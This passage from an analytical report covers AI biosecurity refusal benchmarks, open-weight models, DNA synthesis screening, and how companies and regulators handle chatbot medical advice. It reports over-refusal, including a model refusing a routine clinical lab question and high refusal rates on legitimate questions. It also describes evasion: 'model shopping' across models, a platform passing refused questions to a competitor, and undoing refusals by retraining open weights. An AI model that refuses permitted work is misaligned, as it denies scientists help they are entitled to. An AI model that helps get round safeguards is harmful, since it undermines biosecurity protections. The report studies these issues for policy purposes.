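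The difference arises because Weidener and colleagues assign labels by rule. They label a prompt dual-use if its target is on a US list of dangerous agents or is marked as a toxin in a protein database, whatever the user wants to do with it. Anyone can check a rule like this, and it leaves no room for favoritism. But it depends only on the target, while the Biological Weapons Convention's prohibitions depend mainly on purpose.

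SecureBio relied on expert judgment. Its restricted tiers include examples of laboratory safety paperwork, because someone could use them to obtain controlled materials. A scientist setting up a new laboratory might consider a request for these examples routine. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that deciding where risk begins is partly subjective.

Wintermute and colleagues used publication as their standard for routine work, and argue that refusing such a task is stricter than the existing safeguards at scientific journals. Publication is a reasonable starting point, but an editor who accepts a paper has not decided that a chatbot should help anyone repeat and adapt the method. The researchers say that their routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that a benchmark cannot prescribe one correct pattern of refusal.

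Researchers do not yet know how far experts agree on these questions. BioTIER includes only prompts on which its reviewers reached a consensus, which makes the labels more dependable but removes the disputed cases that would show how much experts disagree. RefusalBench reports high agreement among its judges, but the judges were AI models deciding whether an answer was a refusal, not whether the model should have refused. Weidener and colleagues say that independent experts still need to assess the borderline refusals.

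The labels in the smaller datasets have been less thoroughly checked. According to Mahato, no independent experts have confirmed BioCalibrate's labels, and the set of legitimate questions on which Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% was still awaiting review by several people. He warns that benchmark labels are "not policy truth". Kumar found that the best-calibrated of eight models refused only 28% of the most dangerous queries, while the strictest model on BioTIER refused 96% of the restricted prompts. The two tests used different prompts, models and labels, so these figures don't show whether safeguards are nearly adequate or mostly absent.

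In a fairly simple study, researchers could ask virologists, doctors and biosecurity specialists to judge independently whether a model should refuse each of a few hundred realistic requests, and could publish how the experts split. Developers could then distinguish requests that most experts would refuse from those that divide them evenly, and perhaps allow the disputed ones only for users with trusted access.

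The people who set the labels also have interests. SecureBio works to prevent biological catastrophes. Sentinel Bio, Coefficient Giving and several AI companies funded BioTIER, though the paper says they had no part in its design or writing. The RefusalBench researchers all work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and write for people who build automated research tools on these models. LatchBio, which produced BioSecBench-Refusal with the firm American Wetware, ran the tests on its own platform for biology agents. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes a co-author, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, on using leading models for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration."

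Each group's main finding suits its interest. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found little over-refusal, while LatchBio and its partners, who want to use the models for research, found a lot. That is a reason to examine how they chose their prompts, but not to dismiss the results. Both groups also reported findings that don't suit their interests. SecureBio reported that the strictest models refuse many harmless questions, and LatchBio and its partners reported that agents miss most concealed hazards.

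Developers have no common standard for testing whether models refuse the right biology questions. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with false positive rates on harmless prompts. It also recommends separate results for each way a company offers a model, since vetted scientists and the public may get different safeguards under the same model name.

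None of these benchmarks includes results for Fable 5, even though its launch filter diverted nearly all biology questions to an older model. A tester would first have to decide whether an answer from the older model counts as a refusal.

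## Open-weight models and checks on DNA orders

A company's refusal achieves little if the same person can get the answer from another model. *Open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are the hardest to bring under a common rule. When people run such a model on their own computers, its developer cannot monitor their conversations, suspend their access or withdraw the model. Users can also leave out any safety classifier and undo the model's refusals with further training.

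### How much other models answer

No open-weight model tested on BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal benchmark, refused even half of the restricted prompts. OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the most, at 47.1%, followed by a smaller GPT-oss model at 37.1% and GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 33.4%. Some of these prompts are dual-use questions, so not all of the answers were equally dangerous.

Marshall and colleagues also estimated what a person could learn by "model shopping", or trying one model after another. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, alone answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts (95%). Using six models raised the total to 388, and adding more did not increase it. Four leading closed models together answered about 60%, and Claude Opus 4.8 contributed nothing to that total.

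However, BioTIER doesn't check whether the answers are right. A permissive model that knows little virology may give a novice confident but wrong answers, so the danger comes from models that are both permissive and capable. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by around four months. Epoch AI also found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index of general ability.

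The lag between open-weight and closed models varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the true gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, so a measured gap of four months would really be nearly eight. None of these figures is specific to biology, but they all suggest that closed models lead by months rather than years.

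### A clinical question that Claude refused

In September 2026, microbial genomics researcher Bede Constantinides and molecular biologist Joshua Quick compared open and closed models on a question from their field and published the results on bede.im as *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). They asked about a soap-like plant compound that laboratories use to break open human cells in a patient's sample and remove the human DNA, which makes the DNA of any microbes easier to read.

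Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did all four open-weight models, and Quick graded the answers:

| Model | Grade at "high" effort | Grade at "max" effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | Not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 70% | 75% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 70% | Not available |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60% | 85% |

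Two open models beat Opus 5 when run at maximum effort, though none did at the same effort setting. DeepSeek's better answer cost five cents, compared with $2.15 for Opus 5's.

This test used one prompt, and the person who wrote the question also graded the answers. It shows that a refusal can inconvenience an honest scientist without keeping the information from anyone, but it did not measure how well open models answer dangerous questions. The researchers advise colleagues whose field triggers Anthropic's filter to find a backup model. If the backup is an open model on the laboratory's own computers, no AI company can monitor how people use it.

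### Removing hazardous material before training

The main safeguard proposed for open-weight models is to remove hazardous material from the training data, which *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents as a way to build in tamper-resistant safeguards. Anyone with the weights can reverse refusal training, but if a model never learned the material, an attacker would have to find the missing texts and train the model on them, and a novice may not know which texts matter.

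How much general ability a model loses probably depends on how much the developer removes from its training data. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing only the material in BioTIER's most dangerous tier, which they consider a tiny fraction of biomedical knowledge. They would keep dual-use material in the data and let verified scientists ask about it.

Only developers of closed models can give scientists more access than the public. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same file, so its developer has to include the dual-use material for everyone or for no one. If the developer leaves it out, virologists can still use a closed model with trusted access, but only if they can get vetted.

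Filtering also controls only what a model learns in training. The models in Constantinides and Quick's comparison had tools for finding and reading scientific papers, so they did not have to rely on what they had learned. A filtered model with the same tools could read a hazardous paper when someone asked about it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a filtered model might also work out some of the missing material from related texts. Filtering has to happen before training, so it does not affect the permissive models that people have already downloaded.

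Filtering seems most useful against a novice who doesn't know what to look up. It works only if all the developers of the most capable open models adopt it, because a single developer that declines can supply everyone else with an unfiltered model.

### The June 2026 letter

Many experts want stronger checks at the point where a plan requires physical materials, because no company can control what every model outputs. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, also signed (Quartz, 2026). The DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed too, according to *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

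*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, published by GEN in 2026, calls the evidence on what AI means for present biological threats "genuinely mixed". It argues that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons may nevertheless erode, and that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. Researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, which showed that a virus can be built this way (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026).

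The AI companies were asking for rules that would mostly burden another industry. But the DNA makers who signed have their own reason to want them, because firms that check orders now compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks.

### How screening works

Laboratories order custom DNA online, like other supplies. A company that screens orders compares the requested sequence with a list of *sequences of concern*, stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also checks that the customer is real and has a legitimate use for the order. A vaccine laboratory may legitimately need part of a dangerous virus, so the company has to investigate a match before it ships or refuses the order.

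The letter also asks companies to keep records of what they sell. If a dangerous order gets past screening, investigators can use them to trace it to the buyer, and the risk of being traced may deter some people from ordering.

Screening has an advantage over a chatbot's refusal. People who put a question to six chatbots need only one to answer, and five refusals do little to stop them. If they try six DNA suppliers, each may ask who they are and report them. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out goals for 2030 that rely on this difference. They write for Sentinel Bio, which also helped fund BioTIER. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen, and they want it to be hard for a malicious buyer to tell which ones do not.

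### What US policy now requires

Screening of DNA orders in the United States began as a voluntary practice, and leading suppliers formed a consortium for it in 2009. The Biden administration issued a federal framework in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) wrote to ask whether the office had done so.

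The White House issued the replacement DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, explains the policy's main terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

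The policy also covers *benchtop synthesizers*, machines that make DNA in a laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the institution.

The 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers to declare that they complied, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and test the screening systems. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

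### The gaps in screening

The policy's largest gap is that it binds only people and organizations with federal research funding. It covers university scientists, whose institutions already supervise them, but a private company or an individual with no institution can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. A supplier that serves both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

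Congress could close this gap. One bill, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require every supplier that sells to US customers to screen orders, and would also require audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The letter asked Congress to act in its 2026 session. By mid-November, NTI was urging lawmakers to merge the House and Senate bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

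Experts interviewed by *Science* named other weaknesses in the policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy and thought it would make misuse harder, but he criticized the 50-nucleotide minimum because shorter orders go unchecked. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules do not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter an organism's DNA without ordering any. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work in so little time.

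AI may also weaken screening. Ossoff's letter cites research in which AI tools designed new protein sequences that imitate known dangerous ones. A system that looks for close matches to a list could miss such a sequence, so NTI wants NIST to test screening systems against both known and AI-designed sequences.

The US policy does not directly bind foreign suppliers, so a buyer may find one abroad under looser rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks access to the US market may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening without a treaty. That seems plausible for large exporters, but less so for small suppliers with no American customers.

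### Are strict chatbot rules pointless without these measures?

SecureBio says that even the best safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. Organized users do switch models, as in Anthropic's chikungunya case, where a platform passed refused questions to a competitor's model. Marshall and colleagues make the milder claim that one model's refusals provide "incomplete protection".

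The milder claim fits the evidence better, because not everyone switches to an open model. Someone who tries a famous product first, like the hundreds who asked ChatGPT about poisons or biological weapons, may not know which open model to try next, or may give up. ChatGPT's monitoring also could not have raised the alarm about the Brazilian farmer if he had used an open model at home.

Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon that requires ordered DNA. If strict rules on closed models make 20 of them give up and the other 80 find an open model, DNA screening that stops three quarters of those 80 would leave 20.

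| | No DNA screening | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive chatbots | 100 people remain | 25 people remain |
| Strict closed chatbots | 80 people remain | 20 people remain |

In this example, screening reduces the number much more than the chatbot rules do, but the rules still cut it by a fifth, with or without screening. They would achieve nothing only if everyone switched to an open model. Screening cannot stop someone from making a weapon that does not require ordered DNA, such as ricin, or stop a state laboratory that already has the pathogen it wants. In those cases a chatbot's refusal may be one of the few obstacles left, though a weak one against a state.

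Strict chatbot rules can provide some delay, which is useful if someone uses the time to build other defenses. But the delay will probably end before DNA screening is fully in place. If open models trail closed ones by four months, they will match the closed models of November 2026 by about March 2027. Even with an eight-month lag, they would catch up by July, and the DNA policy does not take full effect until October.

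Open models also affect where strict limits are worthwhile. Refusing a dangerous request withholds useful help from an attacker if no open model can match it, but refusing an ordinary clinical question that several open models answer just as well mainly hinders the scientist who asked. Developers could compare their models with the best open ones on each kind of request, and relax the limits on low-risk questions where their own model adds little. They would have to repeat the comparison often, since open models improve every few months.

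## How AI companies and regulators treat medical advice

AI companies withhold some biology answers from the public, but they let their chatbots discuss illness with almost anyone. By July 2026, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health. The companies' rules for these conversations mostly concern who checks the advice before someone relies on it. Governments also regulate medical devices and software that poses as a clinician.

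### OpenAI's clause on licensed advice

In October 2025 OpenAI combined the rules for its products into a single policy. The new *Usage policies* barred people from using OpenAI's services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical or legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Posts on LinkedIn claimed that ChatGPT could no longer give medical or legal advice, and some lawyers celebrated what they took to be a ban on legal advice.

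OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's behavior had not changed. Karan Singhal, the head of its health AI team, said the chatbot had never been a substitute for professional advice but would continue to help people understand health information. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* notes that earlier versions of the policy already mentioned advice that requires a license. A usage policy governs what customers may do with the service, while training and the Model Spec shape what the model will answer, so OpenAI can forbid a use without making the model refuse it.

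The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, reads the clause as essentially an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) mostly agreed, though one of them, Oliver Roberts, said nobody knows whether it will be enough. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, said a malpractice claim requires some kind of contract in which the adviser agrees to give advice. He was talking about lawyers, but medical malpractice claims usually depend on a similar relationship between doctor and patient.

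OpenAI has since rewritten the clause. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, bar customers from building or offering AI tools that give *others* tailored advice requiring a license unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Customers also may not imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials. A person who asks ChatGPT about their own rash is not breaking this rule. A separate clause forbids automating high-stakes medical actions without human review, and OpenAI can grant exceptions to approved partners.

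Oddly, the new wording still holds OpenAI's customers to a stricter rule than OpenAI itself. A start-up that uses OpenAI's models to tell patients whether to change their medication must involve a professional, but ChatGPT can discuss the same medication with the same patients without one. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT supports medical care and does not diagnose or treat. That describes many conversations well, but a patient who asks "Should I stop taking this?" wants advice that normally requires a license to give.

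### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI announced a dedicated health product in January 2026. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), users could connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, then ask ChatGPT to explain test results, help them prepare for an appointment or compare insurance options. OpenAI said the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

More than 260 physicians helped OpenAI develop its health answers over two years, giving feedback on them more than 600,000 times. OpenAI tests the underlying model with HealthBench, which grades answers against criteria written by physicians, including whether the model sends people to a doctor when it should. Outside researchers have since tested how well ChatGPT Health judges urgency.

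At first, OpenAI kept health conversations in a separate space with its own files and memories. In that space, ChatGPT could use context from a user's other chats, such as a recent move, but it could not use anything from the health space in those other chats. OpenAI did not train its main models on health-space conversations.

This separation lasted about six months. Early users held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated space, so when OpenAI opened the product to US adults in July, it let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). For instance, ChatGPT can take account of an allergy when suggesting a restaurant. By default it asks permission each time, but users can choose to always allow it.

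The privacy rules now depend more on which data is involved than on where it is used. OpenAI does not use connected records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its main models or target advertising. Other conversations follow the user's training settings. Someone who connects a hospital record gets this protection automatically, while someone who types the same diagnosis into a chat may have to change a setting to keep it out of training. Users who disconnect a source can expect OpenAI to delete the synced data within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT has already repeated in a conversation stays there until they delete the conversation.

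Consumer health apps fall outside HIPAA, the US medical privacy law that binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health*). ChatGPT users therefore rely largely on OpenAI's own privacy promises, which the company can revise, as it did in July.

### Anthropic's reviewer rule

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on November 12, is more detailed about what counts as medical advice. It treats certain recommendations as high-risk, including diagnosing a condition, changing a medication or its dose, and interpreting a person's symptoms or test results to decide how urgently they need care. A qualified person, licensed where the law requires it, must review such a recommendation and be able to change it before it reaches someone who might rely on it. The customer must also tell the recipient that AI helped produce the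 advice.

The table applies Anthropic's *Usage Policy* to some typical cases.

| Use of Claude | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Explaining how a blood pressure drug works | No review, because this is general information |
| Explaining a diagnosis that a doctor has already given | No review, unless Claude adds a recommendation of its own |
| Advising a patient to change a dose | Review by a qualified person first, and disclosure that AI was involved |
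| Refusing insurance coverage for a treatment | The same review and disclosure |
| Approving coverage for care a clinician has ordered | No review first, where the law allows |
| Adjusting a drug pump without human approval | A qualified person who can stop the pump, and dose limits that do not depend on Claude |

It makes sense to treat insurance approvals and refusals differently, because a mistaken approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal can leave a patient without care.

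Anthropic has changed who must follow these rules. It first applied them to software that was built on its models and affected healthcare decisions, according to *Updating our Usage Policy*. Anthropic's *Usage Policy update* limited them in 2025 to answers that reach consumers, leaving out dealings between businesses. The current rules apply to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents the health changes as clarifications, but as written they make some business uses subject to the rules again.

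Read literally, the rule also creates a problem for patients who use Claude on their own. If someone pastes in a blood test and asks whether to see a doctor, Claude's answer interprets an individual's results without review by a qualified person. OpenAI avoids this problem by limiting its clause to tools that advise others. Anthropic's rule has no such limit, even though the company narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August partly so that people could ask about their lab results. Anthropic presumably does not mean to forbid these questions, and could easily say so.

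Anthropic released Claude for Healthcare a few days after ChatGPT Health came out. It is mainly for hospitals, insurers and health technology companies, which can use it under terms designed to satisfy HIPAA. It connects Claude to references such as Medicare's coverage rules and standard diagnosis codes, which helps with paperwork such as requests for insurance approval. At the same launch, Anthropic let paying US subscribers connect their health records and ask for explanations. The reviewer rule suits the hospital version better because hospitals already employ people who can do the reviewing.

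### Google's search summaries

Many people see Google's AI health answers without choosing to consult a chatbot, because its AI Overviews appear above ordinary search results. A person who searches for a normal test range may read the summary and go no further. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that some of these summaries gave misleading health information, including liver test ranges that were not adjusted for a patient's age or sex. Google removed the summaries for some of the searches involved.

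Removing a summary does less damage than a chatbot's refusal, since the ordinary search results are still on the page. But each removal applies only to a particular search, and a slightly different wording can bring up another summary. Google relies more on warnings and terms of use for Gemini, its chatbot and family of models. It tells users not to treat Gemini's answers as medical advice, and its terms for outside developers have barred them from using Gemini's programming interface in clinical practice.

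### When software becomes a medical device

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent from evidence such as the product's advertising and design. OpenAI's statement that its health product is not for diagnosis or treatment therefore has a legal use as well as a practical one, but it would not be decisive if the other evidence suggested that OpenAI intended those uses.

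The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The software must meet four conditions:

- it does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart trace
- it works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline
- it gives its recommendations to a health professional
- it lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of mainly relying on it.

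The FDA loosened its interpretation of this exemption in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of several options usually counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This removes an incentive for developers to add poor alternatives to a good recommendation.

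The exemption covers only tools for professionals. A program that warns a doctor that a patient's drugs may interact, and shows why, may be exempt from the device rules. If it gives the same warning directly to the patient, this exemption does not apply. The law is stricter about advice to patients, who are the main users of consumer chatbots, because they are less able to spot a mistake.

Makers of consumer products can instead argue that their products offer general information or promote wellness. The FDA revised its guidance on low-risk wellness products at the same time, becoming more lenient toward wearable devices that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, as long as their makers do not promote them for diagnosing or treating disease. A chatbot that suggests an earlier bedtime easily qualifies as a wellness product, but it is much harder to argue this for one that reads a patient's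 kidney results and comments on their drugs. A general-purpose chatbot may do both in a single conversation.

The European Union also uses the maker's intended purpose to decide whether software is a medical device, so general-purpose software does not become one merely because a doctor uses it. But the EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for tools whose reasoning a doctor can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises with the harm that a wrong decision could cause. OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of ChatGPT Health's first release. It did not say why in the announcement, but privacy law and device law would both have made a European launch harder.

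### State laws on chatbots that pose as clinicians

Several US states regulate how chatbots identify themselves. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI developers from using titles, phrases or design features that falsely suggest a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The boards that license doctors and nurses can enforce it. OpenAI's new rule against implying that an AI holds credentials places much the same restriction on its customers worldwide.

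Nevada and Illinois passed laws on AI in mental health care in 2025. Nevada forbids companies from presenting an AI system as capable of providing professional mental health care. Illinois bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists there may use AI for administrative work and, with the client's consent, for some support tasks, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

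These laws work best against products that advertise themselves as therapists. Someone who tells a general chatbot about their depression may get something close to therapy from a product that never claimed to offer it. A law that regulates what products claim to be does little about such conversations, while one that regulates the service itself has to define where emotional support ends and therapy begins.

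### Utah's staged permission

Utah has been testing AI prescribing in stages. A state-approved pilot that began on October 5 lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications, but in those cases a clinician had made the original decision to prescribe.

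Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Physicians supervise it less closely as it treats more people:

| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterward |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The number of cases in each stage limits how precisely the state can estimate the error rate. If reviewers find no serious errors in *n* cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, a statistical rule of thumb for the 95% confidence limit. A perfect record in the first 100 cases would therefore be compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, and a perfect record in 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%, or about one patient in 170. That uncertainty may be tolerable for acne creams, since most mistakes would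 cause irritation or a wasted purchase. It would be far too great for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, so extending the method to riskier medicines would require much longer stages.

By the last stage, most patients will get a prescription that no physician has seen. Anthropic's policy is stricter than the state's. Its reviewer rule requires a qualified person to review each recommendation before the patient receives it, so Anthropic would not allow this in a service built on Claude, even with the state's approval.

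### How health rules differ from weapons rules

Under both Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, a qualified reviewer can make a medical recommendation acceptable, but no reviewer can make help with a biological weapon acceptable. For medical advice, the companies care about the credentials of the person who checks the answer, while for dual-use biology they vet the person or institution that asks the question.

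The companies also enforce the two sets of rules differently. A classifier can block a dangerous biology answer, but when a clinic uses Claude to write a treatment plan, Anthropic usually cannot see whether a doctor read the plan before the patient did. Much of the protection therefore depends on customers following the rules they agreed to. Hospitals and clinics could lose their licenses if they don't, but a small app developer may risk much less.

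### A question about a toxic dose

Some health questions do not fit either approach. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is toxic. The person may be a parent whose toddler has just opened the bottle, a nurse checking a patient's chart or someone considering suicide, and all of them might use the same words.

Several of Anthropic's rules could apply to a question about a medicine. Its policy requires review for judgments about how urgently a particular child needs care, but not for general information about a medicine. The policy also forbids seeking methods of suicide or self-harm, and OpenAI bans facilitating either. Fable 5.2's biology filter might treat the question as toxicology and pass it to Opus 5, but that would not make the answer safer for the person at risk.

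The usual health safeguards do not help much. A nurse needs an accurate figure, but the same figure could hurt someone who is suicidal, and telling that person the answer came from AI does not reduce the risk. Human review would take too long for a parent with an urgent question. A flat refusal is also a poor choice, because it delays the parent and turns away a person in crisis who has reached out.

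A better answer would start with advice that is safe for all of them, which is to call a poison center or emergency services immediately if anyone may have taken too much, without waiting for symptoms. The parent does not need the toxic threshold, since the poison center will work out the risk from the product, the child's weight and the time elapsed. The chatbot can then ask what happened and offer crisis support if the person seems to be in danger. The nurse would do better with a tool set up by the hospital, where the model can reasonably treat users as clinicians. On a public chatbot, the nurse may have to look up the figure elsewhere, which is usually a minor inconvenience.

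Like OpenAI's biology rule, this answer withholds a detail, but it is meant for a user who may be suicidal. A developer might suspend the account of someone seeking a weapon. Doing the same to a suicidal person could cut off a conversation in which they might still accept help.

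## Trials and tests of chatbot health advice

How much checking a chatbot's medical advice needs depends on how often the advice is wrong and what people do with it. Results vary widely between studies, partly because in some studies members of the public or clinicians used the model, while in others researchers only graded its answers to written cases.

### The Oxford trial

The best evidence about the public comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized controlled trial led by researchers at the University of Oxford and published in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and asked them to judge medical scenarios as if they were the patient. In one scenario, a student at the cinema with friends suddenly gets a very severe headache.

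Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions a reasonable person should consider. Participants chose one of five levels of care and named the conditions behind their choice. They got credit for naming conditions if at least one was on the doctors' list.

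The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service site.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%.

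The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did, making them roughly 1.4 times as likely to succeed. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. Across all groups, about 43% of choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

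In the trial, chatbots made people worse at identifying the illness and had no measurable effect on their choice of care, though with 600 responses in each group the trial could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. The choice of care probably matters more for safety, because a person who goes to the emergency department with the wrong illness in mind will still see a doctor.

Participants may not have noticed that the chatbot had failed to help. Those who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

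### Where the conversations broke down

The models' knowledge got lost in two places, as Bean and colleagues found by searching every conversation for the names of conditions.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one when talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first problem was that participants left out information the model needed. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely and found such omissions in the participant's first message in 16 of them. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant whose scenario involved gallstones never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, though these details could have pointed to the cause.

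Two participants given the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care for possible bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, since the messages were so similar, but only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign of such a bleed. A doctor would have asked the first participant whether it did. The model was wrong to reassure that participant, who had no way of knowing that this detail mattered, without asking about it.

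The second loss came after the model replied. Relevant conditions came up in at least about two thirds of the conversations, but only about a third of participants' final answers included one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were right, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

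The models also made plain mistakes. In a single conversation, one model recommended calling part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Others gave a good first answer but added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. Some participants caught the errors, including one who got Llama 3 to return to kidney stones after it misread the symptoms, but another took the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

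### How much of this still applies

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are more than two years out of date. None was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Newer models have more medical knowledge, and OpenAI says its own have become better at asking for missing context, the skill that would have helped most in these transcripts. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what chatbots can do.

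Search results have changed too. In 2024, few searches produced an AI summary, so the trial compared chatbots with ordinary websites. Anyone repeating the trial would have to decide whether to let the control group use those summaries.

The participants were not ill. They earned £2.25 for taking part and had to pick out the important symptoms from a written story that included irrelevant details. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it worse. The scenarios also covered fairly common conditions, for which search works well, so a chatbot might compare better with search on a rare disease.

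Newer models' higher test scores do not show that they would help people more. Bean and colleagues gave their models medical licensing examination questions on the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on these questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. The researchers then replaced the participants with a second AI model playing the patient. These simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than the real people. They also mostly struggled with different scenarios than the real people did.

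Developers that test health products on simulated patients are likely to miss problems at the two steps where the real conversations failed, because an AI model playing a patient tends to describe its symptoms in an orderly way and accept good advice.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

Two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well it handled triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used vignettes (short written descriptions of a patient) rather than having people use the product as patients would.

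The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. They then made 16 variations of each of the 60 vignettes by changing whether the patient was Black or white, was a man or a woman, faced an obstacle to getting care, and had a friend or relative who played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 resulting prompts, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

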